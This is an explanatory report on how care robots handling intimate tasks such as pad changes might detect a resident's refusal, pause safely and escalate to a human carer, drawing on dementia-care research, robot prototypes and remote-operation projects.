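# Care robots that stop at a refusal and hand the decision to a human carer

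## What happens when a care robot meets a refusal

A care robot is a machine that helps an old, ill or disabled person with daily life. Most of those in use today carry things, give reminders or keep watch. Engineers are also working on robots that wash, change, feed and move people. People often resist this kind of physical care, a problem that rarely arises when a robot fetches a water bottle. In some designs, the robot responds to resistance by stopping and calling a human carer, who decides what happens next.

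The rest of this report uses one fictional example. At 02:40 in a care home, a robot begins to change the wet incontinence pad of a woman with advanced dementia, and she pushes its arm away. One care worker is on duty for 50 residents. No robot in routine use changes pads on its own, but care workers already face refusals like hers.

The robot has four options. It can carry on, which gets her dry but means overpowering her arm. It can coax her, by explaining again more slowly or promising a cup of tea. It can leave without calling anyone and offer the same change again later, which spares the care worker but leaves the woman lying in urine for longer. Or it can stop and call the care worker, who may have to leave somebody else to come. This report is about stopping and calling, and the other options matter mostly for comparison.

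In this report, a refusal is any sign that the person does not want the care, whether in words or by turning away, gripping, pushing or stiffening. The woman's push is a refusal, and it makes the pad change a contested care task, which is a physical care task that the person refuses or resists while someone else thinks it necessary. In a pause, the robot stops the task and brings itself and the person to a safe position, leaving open whether the task resumes. In an escalation, the robot calls a human to decide about the task or take it over. The responder is whoever receives that call. Here it is the care worker on shift, but elsewhere it might be a relative, a nurse on call or a remote operator who sees through the robot's cameras. In a hand-back, the task itself returns to a human carer, who then does it, changes it or leaves it undone. Escalation can happen without hand-back. For example,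 the care worker might answer the call and tell the robot to try again in half an hour.

### Why the push counts

The woman may well lack the legal capacity to decide about her care, which roughly means the ability to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. She may not know that she is wet, or what the machine beside her bed is for. Her push still has more authority than a mechanical obstruction, and the first reason is that a refusal carries information.

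Refusals are common in moderate and advanced dementia, according to *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, a 2025 research review that counts moving away, clamping the jaw, stiffening and anger among them. The word "refusal" is slightly misleading because it suggests a deliberate act. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (2022) points out that some researchers prefer to define these actions as meaningful communication that the care itself provokes. *Reducing refusals of care through improved personal care interactions* (2024) lists possible causes, including pain, hunger, psychotic symptoms, failure to understand what the carer intends, and carers who talk down to the person or press on when she is uncertain. *Nurturing Attentiveness* (2024) adds anxiety, the carer's pace and delirium, an acute confusion that often has a physical cause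 and needs a doctor. If the robot finishes the change despite the refusal, nobody learns what caused it.

Pain can lead residents to refuse care, and carers can do something about it. Ahn and Horgas (2013), in *The relationship between pain and disruptive behaviors*, a study of the records of 56,577 Florida nursing home residents with dementia, explain that residents who can no longer put pain into words may express it through disruptive behaviour. Vinoo (2021), in *Dementia Care*, describes a project with 150 residents in the six memory care units of one large New York institution, where staff learned to assess and treat pain systematically. Pain management improved from 40% to 90%, and rejection of care fell from 80% to 30%. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single institution, so other changes over the same months may explain part of the drop. Still, a fall of that size suggests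 that many of those residents had been refusing care because it hurt.

All of this evidence concerns care by humans, and a robot may add other causes of refusal. Nordgren, an ethicist at Linköping University, suggests in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (2017) that unfamiliar technology may make people with dementia particularly anxious, and that they may not understand that a robot is only a machine.

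A refusal can also express a settled wish. Perhaps the woman has always hated strangers undressing her. Nordgren notes that a person may be competent about some things and not others, and that this can change over time. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that relatives and friends who know a person's values can convey them when she no longer can, and that doing so preserves a form of her autonomy. But the same relatives might report that she was always fastidious and would be mortified to lie in a wet bed. Nordgren gives weight to both past and present wishes and follows the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, in holding that neither automatically overrides the other.

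Whatever a woman means by pushing the robot away, holding down her struggling arm can bruise or tear old skin. If she doesn't understand why a machine is holding her, she has good reason to struggle harder. Continuing despite resistance is also a known cause of refusals, so forcing a pad change tonight may make her resist more tomorrow.

Care left undone after a refusal can lead to soreness, infection and loss of dignity. Home-care nurses interviewed for *Autonomy conquers all* (2022) described one patient who had gone months without a shower. A patient pushing the robot away is a strong reason to stop and find out what is wrong, but it doesn't settle whether somebody should change the patient's pad before morning.

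### How far a robot may press

Between accepting a no and overriding it lies a lot of ground, and Nordgren maps it in more detail than most. The default is to accept the no, since the shower or the meal can often wait. If it cannot, carers have eight methods of influence, which Nordgren orders from gentle to forcible:

- information fitted to the person's understanding
- a rephrased question
- rational argument
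- nudging, which means presenting the same choice in a more inviting way
- a reward, such as ice cream after the shower
- an appeal to the doctor's authority
- deception, such as pills hidden in food
- coercion

Coercion, if justified at all, is a last resort for people with the most advanced dementia and for urgent care essential to survival, health or hygiene. Carers should keep it to a minimum. Before anyone applies pressure, professionals and close relatives should agree that it serves the person's interest and agree on how to apply it.

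Nordgren accepts less pressure for assistive technology than for food and washing, which are necessities. Fall detectors, GPS alarms and robots are usually useful extras, and pressing someone to accept a device is harder to defend when she has to pay for it herself. Nordgren would let carers use the four gentlest methods to get someone to accept a robot, and perhaps also rewards and the doctor's authority. They should avoid deception and coercion, because more help from human carers is a better alternative.

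A pad-changing robot fits this scheme awkwardly. The robot is assistive technology, but the clean pad is hygiene, and a person can refuse one while accepting the other. If the woman objects to the machine, Nordgren's argument is a reason not to force it on her, and she may not resist a human carer. If she objects to the change, the default is still to accept her refusal for the moment, though the case for some pressure grows as the hours pass. A robot will struggle to tell which she is refusing, but a carer at the bedside can often find out by offering to change the pad herself. That seems to me the best argument for calling someone, but it depends on a carer being available. Nordgren could treat human help as the obvious alternative, but that help is much less dependable with one worker for 50 residents.

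People who live and work in care homes make a similar distinction. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at one nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. One relative said that if a resident did not want to go, the robot "should motivate but not decide". Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first, but all the groups ranked the resident's autonomy above the benefit of the therapy. A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could sense when a further attempt was pointless.

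The agreement did not extend to residents walking back to their rooms alone, where one caregiver put safety ahead of autonomy because some residents cannot judge the danger. The stakes were also much lower than in the night scene. Missing a therapy session does little damage, the robot never touches anyone's body, and the five residents were well enough to discuss it. The findings support a robot that accepts a refusal, but they are weaker evidence on who should decide when accepting it would leave someone in a wet bed for hours.

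### What care robots can do in late 2026

The most advanced public demonstration of robotic lifting comes from AIREC, a humanoid on a wheeled base at Waseda University in Tokyo. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained its control policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Without human help, the robot then lifted a medical mannequin from a bed, carried it to a wheelchair and set it down. Earlier Japanese robots moved real people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver had to help with steps such as lifting the legs.

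The team tested AIREC under easy conditions, using a 15 kg mannequin with its wrists and knees loosely wrapped together. In a replica bedroom, the robot replayed a recorded movement without adjusting to the mannequin's movements, and some runs failed. AIREC can carry at most about 35 kg. Holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take roughly 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, but its motors can supply only 220.

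AIREC already stops by itself when its balance point leaves a square 12 cm across or a joint exceeds its limits. A patient's push might trigger such a stop by accident, but the system does not treat the push as an objection. To prepare the policy for spasms and tremors, Miller and colleagues applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest, and the policy learned to hold the body tighter and closer. That is the right response to a spasm in mid-air, because a robot with a looser grip could drop the patient. But the robot also senses a refusal as a force on the body, so a robot trained only to complete the transfer could learn to grip a resisting person harder.

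The robots now in homes do simpler work. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that costs nearly $30,000 and has a telescoping gripper. In one New Hampshire flat, it reminds a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise, and prompts him to wash himself once he has gone into the bathroom. It asks whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or no, so he can refuse with one word. Some pressure is still possible, though. The University of New Hampshire's account of its home tests (UNH, 2026) describes a robot that gives health prompts and also makes sure the person complies.

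Care homes divide the work in much the same way. The Korean journalist 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*, reports on a Japanese laundry robot whose developers want it to take over work that care staff need not do themselves. In China, 王 (2026), in *550万护理缺口，养老机器人能填补吗？*, finds that monitoring and night patrols have come first, while mature products for turning, moving, bathing and toileting people are still scarce. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) mentions a Shenzhen company's humanoids for toileting, bathing and feeding, and pilots of similar products in care homes, though a pilot is still some way from a robot working alone at night.

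Carers seem open to physical help from robots, with reservations. For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The caregivers expected slightly less benefit from robots that help patients into bed than from robots that deliver supplies. One objected that someone would have to watch a lifting robot the whole time, so using it might take extra time.

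Forecasts for the harder tasks differ by years. The Japanese programme behind AIREC aims to build a robot that can change a diaper by 2030, APPSO reports, and the project's leader expects AIREC to reach medical and care institutions around the same time, according to 王. The Munich robotics professor Alexander König, in ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026), expects no major breakthrough before 2036. On either timetable, designers and care homes still have time to choose what a robot does when someone pushes it away. That choice should come early in development because it affects the hardware and training as well as the final settings. AIREC still lacks the whole-body touch sensing that could register a push anywhere on its body, and its policy learned to tighten its hold because its makers rewarded completed transfers.

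## When the robot should pause, and what a pause does

A care robot's makers have to decide which signs should stop it. These could be a spoken no, a stop button, contact force above a limit, turning away, stiffening, or distress in the face or voice. Researchers have built several of these triggers into prototypes that dress, wash and feed people. They tested these prototypes mostly on healthy volunteers or on disabled people who could say what they wanted, so the results apply only loosely to people with advanced dementia.

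### Commands, and waiting for a yes

A direct command is the easiest trigger to interpret. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, gave users a stop button that filled the tablet screen while the robot was moving. In 100 feeding attempts by people with motor impairments, the robot failed once, because somebody hit the button by accident. A participant with numb fingers wanted physical buttons instead of the touchscreen. *FEAST* (2025), another mealtime robot, combines accessible buttons with microphones and cameras so that users can signal in different ways.

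A button only helps a person who can reach it and remembers what it does. *SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone with a T-shirt halfway over her head may be unable to see a joystick.

A person can make a request by speaking instead of pressing a button, but the robot has to understand it. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a bed-bathing robot that responds to a remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit" by slightly reducing the force on the abdomen. Its software can represent four requests about a body part (much less force, slightly less, slightly more and much more), but not "leave me alone".

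A robot can also wait for a yes. In one SPARCS scenario, the person turns towards the robot to show that they want a bite, then opens their mouth to accept it. The robot keeps the food out of their mouth until both signs appear, so it never has to recognise a refusal. The team demonstrated this on people simulating a disability. In *Towards Wearable Interfaces for Robotic Caregiving*, Padmanabha, Majidi and Erickson (2025) want robots to pick up such cues from sensors worn on the head and neck, which register head position, chewing and swallowing. Their first data came from people without impairments, but the final test of *WAFFLE* (2025), a system of the same kind, was with two people who had motor impairments.

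Waiting for a yes suits meals because the robot offers each bite separately. A pad change is one long task, and it wouldn't be sensible to ask for consent at every small step. But the robot could still wait for some sign of acceptance before it lifts the blanket and again before it undoes the pad.

### Force limits

When a person gives no command, most of these prototypes stop or pause based on measured force. The feeding robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) aborts its movement above 3 newtons, which is mild contact. The dressing robot in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stops at 18 newtons. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) treats anything up to 15 newtons as normal and 15 to 35 as a possible snag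 in the garment. Above 35, the robot pauses and uses a typed chatbot to ask the user what to do. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) also uses preset force limits, for feeding and preparing meals.

| Prototype | Task | What stops it | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Feeding | Stop button, or a monitor that detects unusual sounds, forces and movements | 10 able-bodied people and 9 with motor impairments |
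| *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* | Feeding inside the mouth | 3 newtons, or a stop button for participant and supervisor | 11 able-bodied people |
| *Embodiment Meets Environment* | Feeding and meal preparation | Preset force limits | 5 people per task |
| Hao and colleagues | Dressing | 18 newtons, a request, or more than 10 steps without progress | 12 volunteers aged 21 to 39 |
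| Rafiq and colleagues | Dressing | 35 newtons, or a typed message | 2 healthy people from the research group |
| *PrioriTouch*, Madan and colleagues | Bed bathing | A comfort limit for each body part, or a spoken complaint | 8 people without visible mobility limitations |

A force limit prevents injuries. When Rafiq and colleagues switched off their robot's controls, forces climbed to between 40 and 60 newtons before the user hit the emergency stop. With the controls on, the robot paused about five thousandths of a second after the force from the first serious snag passed 35 newtons, but that force had passed 15 newtons more than seven seconds earlier. How long a person has to struggle therefore depends on where the designers set the limit.

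Designers usually set the force at which a robot stops by reference to pain, comfort or snagged cloth, but a refusal may involve much less force than any of these. If a frail woman can push with no more than ten newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, neither dressing robot will stop for her on force alone. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) sets cautious limits of 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen, each about a third of the published pain limit. Even with these limits, the robot would keep working against a weak push.

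Training can widen the gap. Hao and colleagues trained a robot to finish putting on a sleeve despite "non-cooperative" arm movements, such as scratching an itch or a spasm. The robot covered 85% of the arm's length on average, and the volunteers mostly found it comfortable. This helps someone who wants the shirt on but can't hold her arm still. But the same skill, like AIREC's tighter hold, would also work on someone who is trying to pull her arm away. The other stopping rule in Hao's robot gives some protection, since each step takes about a second and a person who blocks all progress for just over ten seconds will end the attempt.

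PrioriTouch comes closer to what people object to, because it takes account of where they accept touch. Madan, Lin and colleagues surveyed 98 people, many of them disabled, about robot contact on 37 regions of the body. The comfort limit for a region is then

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × acceptance ratio,

where the acceptance ratio is how often respondents chose that region, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. A region chosen half as often as the favourite gets a limit of 35% of its pain limit. Respondents rarely chose the buttocks or genitals, so the formula puts the limit there near zero. A pad-changing robot that followed it would stop at almost the first touch. That reflects how people feel about intimate contact, but a robot working to this limit could never change a pad, even for someone who wanted it to.

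*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) recorded humans bathing other people and found that, when they used both hands, the hand supporting the body pressed harder than the hand doing the wiping. If the whole robot has a single force limit, one low enough to detect resistance at the sponge could therefore also trip whenever the robot supports a leg. The people being bathed also moved a great deal, both voluntarily and because the washing moved them, so movement alone is poor evidence of refusal. The researchers tested the robot version only on a motionless mannequin.

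Mechanical safeguards have even less to do with refusal. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding utensil that snaps off at 65 newtons. It could protect a person's mouth if the software failed, but someone who refuses food by turning her head away will not break it.

### Faces and stiff limbs

A distressed face might reveal a refusal that involves little force, but cameras read faces badly in care settings. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) filmed older people walking with a robot but had to discard the facial data because the lighting varied, the cameras were too far away and the participants looked down. A face half buried in a pillow in a dark bedroom would be even harder to read.

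Software can misread an expression even when the picture is clear. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software often labelled faces "Sad" or "Disgust" when the older person was concentrating on a question. A robot that stopped at every frown would often interrupt someone who was only working out what it had said.

Stiffening is just as ambiguous. To set their force limits, Rafiq and colleagues had an occupational therapist dress healthy people who held their arms in the rigid postures common after a stroke. A person who has had a stroke may be that rigid all day, whether or not she wants the shirt. A human carer can tell the difference because she knows how the arm usually feels. A robot would need a record of each person's usual resistance and a way to detect changes from it.

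### The price of each mistake

Any detector will miss some refusals and raise some false alarms, and its makers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. In an invented example, a robot makes 200 care contacts in a night and residents refuse 20 of them. A sensitive detector catches 90% of the refusals and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 180 contacts. A strict detector catches 70% and raises a false alarm on 1%.

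| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stop the robot | 18 | 14 |
| Refusals the robot overrides | 2 | 6 |
| False pauses | 9 | about 2 |
| All pauses | 27 | about 16 |

If the robot misses a refusal, it keeps handling the resident after she has objected. A false pause is also bad for her, because she lies uncovered for longer, and it takes up a carer's time if the robot calls one. With the strict detector, the robot makes about seven fewer false pauses than with the sensitive one, but it overrides four more refusals. The strict detector is the better choice only if overriding a refusal is less than about twice as bad as a false pause. I doubt many people would accept that for intimate care.

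The sensitive detector looks worse where refusals are rare. If residents refused only 4 of the 200 contacts, it would catch about four and raise about ten false alarms, so most of its pauses would be mistakes. A carer might then start to assume that the robot had stopped by mistake. The averages also don't show which residents get overridden. If the detector depends on force, the refusals it misses will come mainly from the weakest residents.

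Park and colleagues made their feeding robot's monitor less sensitive for the study with eight disabled users, to avoid false alarms. That was reasonable because an experimenter stood by with a stop button throughout. Nobody is standing by in the care home at 02:40, so the case for a sensitive detector is stronger there.

The designers can reduce the trade-off by letting the robot pause without calling the care worker. It could stop for a few seconds on weak evidence, such as a slight push, and check whether the resistance continues. It would call only on stronger evidence, so 27 pauses could lead to fewer than 27 calls.

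### Stopping safely

A pause involves several actions, and the first is to stop pressing without creating a new danger. Rafiq and colleagues' dressing robot switches to a mode in which its arm yields when someone moves it, but a robot holding a person in the air can't just go limp. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) makes a similar point about factory humanoids, whose safe state after a stop is standing in balance, because they would collapse without power.

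Next, the robot withdraws. Park and colleagues' feeding robot moves its arm back to where the task began and keeps the spoon level so no food spills. PrioriTouch retracts to a preset position. These movements make the robot safe, but a person halfway through a pad change also needs someone to lower her leg, roll her back from the edge of the bed and cover her.

After a pause, either the robot or a person has to decide whether the task may resume. The factory humanoid stays still until an operator clears the cause and acknowledges the stop. Under that rule, every pause in a care home would require a human. PrioriTouch instead responds to a complaint by trying gentler movements in a simulated copy of the scene, then resumes without calling a carer. Seven of its eight testers preferred it to a simpler method, but they were volunteers who had agreed to the wash and could describe what hurt. If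 a robot resumed by itself with the woman in the care home, it might adjust its pressure when she wanted it to leave.

The harm a pause does depends heavily on when it comes. If the woman pushes before the robot has undone anything, she stays wet but warm and covered. If she pushes after it has removed the old pad, she is half naked on a damp sheet. Bathing has the same problem. The robot in *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) washes, rinses and then dries, so a stop after washing leaves soap on the skin. Leftover soap or water can irritate skin and encourage microbes. *RABBIT* reports tests on 11 people without mobility limitations and one person with multiple sclerosis, whose main discomfort was the soap and water left under the arm. The robot set its force from each person's feedback beforehand and could not adapt if they changed their mind during the wash.

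After a refusal, it seems best to let the robot do only what is needed to leave the person safe, covered and reasonably dry. That would allow it to pull a blanket over a woman, which may mean touching her again while she objects, but not to fit a new pad just because it has already started. A daughter caring for her mother said she carried on through complaints because, once her mother was dressed, going backwards was harder than finishing. She had a point, but a rule based on that argument could excuse finishing almost anything.

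Good preparation shortens the difficult part. The robot can have the clean pad ready before it opens the old one, keep most of her body under the blanket, and check that she accepts just before any step that is hard to undo.

### Leaving and coming back

Human carers often respond to a refusal by leaving and coming back, without calling anyone. For *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, Tamara Backhouse and colleagues interviewed 20 family carers in England, including the daughter, and 12 care assistants from six care homes. All 32 carers physically helped someone with advanced dementia.

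Both groups tried to find the right moment, often judging the person's mood before starting and withdrawing if it seemed wrong. One care assistant described a man sitting wet in his chair who could have been changed only with "extreme violence". The staff were upset about leaving him, but later it was fine. Sometimes carers needed to start earlier. The same daughter had learned to get her mother ready before she fell into a deep evening sleep, because she woke from it confused and shouting.

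Carers also changed what they offered, replacing showers with strip washes, using dry shampoo, or letting a man grow a beard because shaving distressed him. All these choices depended on knowing the person well enough to judge whether a mood would pass, which parts of the task could wait and what to talk about in the meantime. When a care assistant still couldn't manage, she might fetch a colleague the resident knew better, which is close to what a robot does when it hands a task back.

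The interviews don't show how often carers did each of these things, and Backhouse and colleagues acknowledge that people who knowingly use improper methods would probably not volunteer or admit to them. But leaving and returning was an ordinary part of the work in both settings, so carers evidently handle many refusals without calling anyone. A robot that called a human at every refusal would call for help more often than these carers did.

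A robot that leaves, unlike one that only pauses, has judged that the person can safely wait and may feel differently later. The care assistants based that judgement on having known the person for a long time. A robot might make a cruder judgement from its records, which might show, for example, that the woman usually accepts a change when she wakes at five. Without such a record, it has less reason to expect that waiting will help.

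Repeated offers can also become pressure. A robot that came back every 15 minutes from 02:40 would make 16 more offers by 06:40. If the woman gave in to the last one, it might only be because she was exhausted. A human carer has other residents to see, which limits how often she can ask, but a robot could keep asking all night. The wording of an offer can add to the pressure. Care-home staff told Backhouse and colleagues that they used words like "just" and "quick" to make a task sound smaller, and a robot could do this indefinitely.

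Repeated offers still disturb a person with advanced dementia, even if she doesn't remember the earlier ones. She loses sleep, and her irritation may outlast her memory of its cause. If she can't remember having said no, she also can't point out that she has already said it five times, so that information has to come from the robot's log.

The robot can still make a second offer. The man in the wet chair was better off because staff came back, and a single refusal at a bad moment is weak evidence of a lasting wish. But the objection does apply to repeating the same offer without limit. A robot should return only a small, fixed number of times, wait a reasonable time between offers, and change something before it asks again, such as the time of day, the warmth of the room or the way it approaches. It should record every refusal, even if the woman eventually accepts, so that her carers can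 see how hard it was to get her to agree.

For some refusals, the robot should call a carer the first time. If a woman who normally accepts a change suddenly fights it, or cries out when the robot moves her hip, she may be in pain or delirious. Coming back in an hour would only delay finding out.

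## Whom the robot calls and what it hands over

"Calling a carer" can mean several things. At 02:40 the robot might send the care worker a note to read when she has time, ask her whether to try the pad change again, ask her to come to the room, or give a remote operator control of its arms. All of these involve a human, but some give that person very little information and very little to do.

### Four kinds of call

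| What the robot does | What the responder can see | What she can do | What she can authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs someone | The message | Read it and follow up later | Nothing, because the robot has not asked |
| Asks for a decision | The message, perhaps with sound or a picture | Tell the robot to wait, try differently or drop the task | What her role allows, with the same limits on force as at the bedside |
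| Asks someone to come | The person herself | Talk, check for pain, change the pad or leave it | The same, on much better evidence |
| Gives a remote operator control | Camera images, and with some equipment the forces on the arm | Talk, steer the robot, finish or withdraw | No more than if she stood in the room |

Informing someone barely counts as escalation because nobody has to decide anything, but it can still be useful. If the morning shift learns that a resident refused two changes overnight, somebody can check for a cause, such as a sore hip. However, if the care worker doesn't read the note until six, the robot has in effect decided by itself to leave the woman wet for more than three hours.

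When the robot asks for a decision, the care worker can answer from another resident's room. This is quicker than a visit, but she has to rely on the robot's account of what happened. If she visits, she can see whether the woman is frightened and offer to change the pad herself. A visit is also the only option in the table that allows a true hand-back, because when a remote operator takes over, a human is in charge again but the robot's arms still touch the woman.

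The law on what a responder may authorise differs by country. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects carers who look after someone without capacity if they reasonably believe that the care is in that person's best interests. If they use restraint, which includes using force to do something the person resists, they must also reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be in proportion to that harm. A daughter cannot consent for her mother without a lasting power of attorney covering health and welfare or an appointment by the court, and even then the conditions on restraint apply to her.

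So a tap on "continue" is not enough by itself, because the person tapping must reasonably believe the force is necessary, and two lines of text may not give her grounds to. Parliament also wrote the Act with human carers in mind, and it is unclear how it applies when a robot uses force and someone in another town approves it.

### What it costs to report a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed an early robot with an explicit rule for when to involve a human. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, they describe programming Nao, a humanoid robot, to remind a patient to take medicine and to e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor, if the patient doesn't comply.

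The overseer first enters the time the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. She also enters the medicine's greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to lose it. The robot then calculates how far each option satisfies or violates its duties to benefit the patient, prevent harm and respect the patient's autonomy, and these values change as time passes. The robot reminds the patient when its ethical principle favours a reminder, and it notifies the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons count notifying too soon as a violation of autonomy because they assume that the patient is a competent adult who is entitled to refuse the medicine.

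*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, presents a larger version that chooses among six actions (charge, remind, engage, warn, notify and seek a task) and scores each one against seven duties. The robot can perceive "refused medication" and "ignored warning", among other things. In the worked example, warning the patient scores −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying the overseer scores −2. The two actions score the same on the other six duties, so nothing in that situation favours notifying over warning. The robot chooses to remind the patient, which scores 0 on autonomy.

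The −2 is a useful reminder that calling a human is not neutral. For the patient, the call brings someone else into a matter she may have thought closed. The woman in the care home is not the competent adult the Andersons had in mind, but she has just pushed away one pair of hands, and the call may bring another.

Their scores don't transfer directly to a pad change, though. A robot that only reminds people cannot force anyone to take a pill, so telling the doctor is about the most intrusive thing it can do. A pad-changing robot could carry on with the change. Calling a carer is less intrusive than that, but more intrusive than leaving and returning. Designers who copied the table would need to add rows for carrying on and for leaving and returning, and the score for carrying on would have to be far worse than −2.

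The overseer's entry on how long the harm would take to occur may be the more valuable part of the design. Someone who knows the patient makes that judgement in advance, so neither the robot nor a tired care worker has to improvise it at night.

### Relatives, call centres and remote carers

Most of the other designs concern a robot that gets stuck. The EU's SRS project worked with Care-O-bot 3, a one-armed wheeled robot from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The robot was meant to fetch and carry things, reach awkward objects and assist in emergencies. Mast, Burmester and colleagues (2012) developed the project's remote help system through six user studies with 241 participants, described in *User-centered design of a dynamic-autonomy remote interaction concept for manipulation-capable robots*.

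Mast, Burmester and colleagues (2015), in *Design of the Human-Robot Interaction for a Semi-Autonomous Service Robot*, describe three tiers:

- The older person starts tasks from a smartphone, and the robot carries them out by itself.
- If it runs into a problem, it first tries a relative or friend, who has a tablet with a room plan and a live picture. The relative can send the robot to a spot on the plan or have it grasp an object that it recognises, but she can't steer its arm by hand.
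- If no relative is available, or the problem is too hard, the robot contacts a centre staffed around the clock. Trained operators there can control the arm and gripper directly, with a 3D model of the room on a large screen.

The team had reason to limit what relatives could do. An early prototype let them drive the robot by watching its video, but it often hit walls and other obstacles because the picture was narrow and the network slow. The designers replaced manual driving with a map and automatic obstacle avoidance. Given those collisions, it would be reckless to let relatives steer an arm around a frail woman's hips over the same kind of connection.

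SRS also had a safeguard that is especially important for refusals. Before anyone gets remote access, the robot opens an audio or video call so the older person can choose whether to let the operator in. The call stays open while the operator works. An older person who understands the question can therefore refuse the operator as well as the robot. A person with advanced dementia may not know who is speaking through the robot or what they would be agreeing to, and their silence shouldn't count as consent.

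DLR, the German Aerospace Center, planned a similar arrangement. In DLR's *SMiLE2gether*, relatives use phones and tablets to help the robots, and professionals step in from a care control centre. *The SMiLE Control Center for Robotic Tele-Healthcare Assistance* shows how one telecare assistant can control robots across Bavaria through a haptic device called HUG. HUG's force feedback could help with refusals, because an operator could feel a weak push against the robot's arm that a camera in a dark bedroom might miss. But DLR describes professional help from a control centre as its vision, and the project ended in September 2024.

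*Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time* (Hannover Messe, 2025) describes a German trial in which care staff remotely operated a humanoid robot in people's homes. The trial was part of the Teleskoop project, run by the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, the Charité hospital in Berlin and the company Devanthro. Staff wore virtual reality headsets to steer the robot, called Robody, which supported people in everyday situations over 23 days in total. The researchers found that having a human operator was important for acceptance. A care worker is also better placed than a technician to recognise a refusal and know what to do about it. The reported results cover acceptance and flexibility but not refused care, so it is unclear whether care workers would recognise a refusal as well through a headset as they do at the bedside.

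The nearest thing to a consumer product is NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists it at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries promised for 2026. Owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it hasn't learned. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners set the hours when human operators may take control and can bar a remotely controlled robot from rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms.

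These rules are sensible for laundry but fit intimate care badly. Nobody can schedule a refusal, and an operator can't help with a pad change in the bedroom if the owner has blocked access to that room. 1X doesn't sell NEO for this kind of work yet. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes help for elderly parents and disabled people as an eventual goal that the company is still refining. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the robot to personal, domestic use, which seems to rule out care homes. They also put buyers on a waiting list without a promised date.

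It is also unclear whether any customer has a Neo yet. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that production is under way in California and that the first private deliveries are planned by the end of the year. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November. Contrary Research's *1X*, an investor's profile, mentions initial consumer deployments but gives no details.

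### When the obstacle is a person's no

In SRS, SMiLE and NEO, the remote human mainly supplies a skill that the robot lacks. If the robot can't find the cup or plan the grasp, a person helps, and the call succeeds if the cup arrives. After a refusal, the robot may be able to change the pad, but it doesn't have permission and probably doesn't know what is wrong. A more skilled operator doesn't solve either problem, and could just be better at finishing the job against the woman's resistance.

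The operator's screen can make this more likely. In SRS, Mast and colleagues gave operators a list of the robot's recent steps, with a red cross at the one that failed. That works well for a bad grasp, but if a woman's push appeared as a red cross next to "remove pad", the operator would see a fault and try to fix it.

Learning from these calls is also risky. The SRS robot was meant to learn new abilities from its operators so that it would need them less over time, and 1X likewise presents its expert sessions as a way for NEO to learn. This works well for handling cups, but an operator might get a pad changed by moving faster than the woman can push. If the robot learns from that session, it will make fewer calls, and its makers may mistake the drop for progress. Sessions that began with a refusal should stay out of the training data unless somebody has checked how they ended.

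Remote control helps even less if she is objecting to the machine itself. The same arm is still coming towards her, so she may not realise that a nurse has taken over. A familiar voice through the speaker might calm her or frighten her more.

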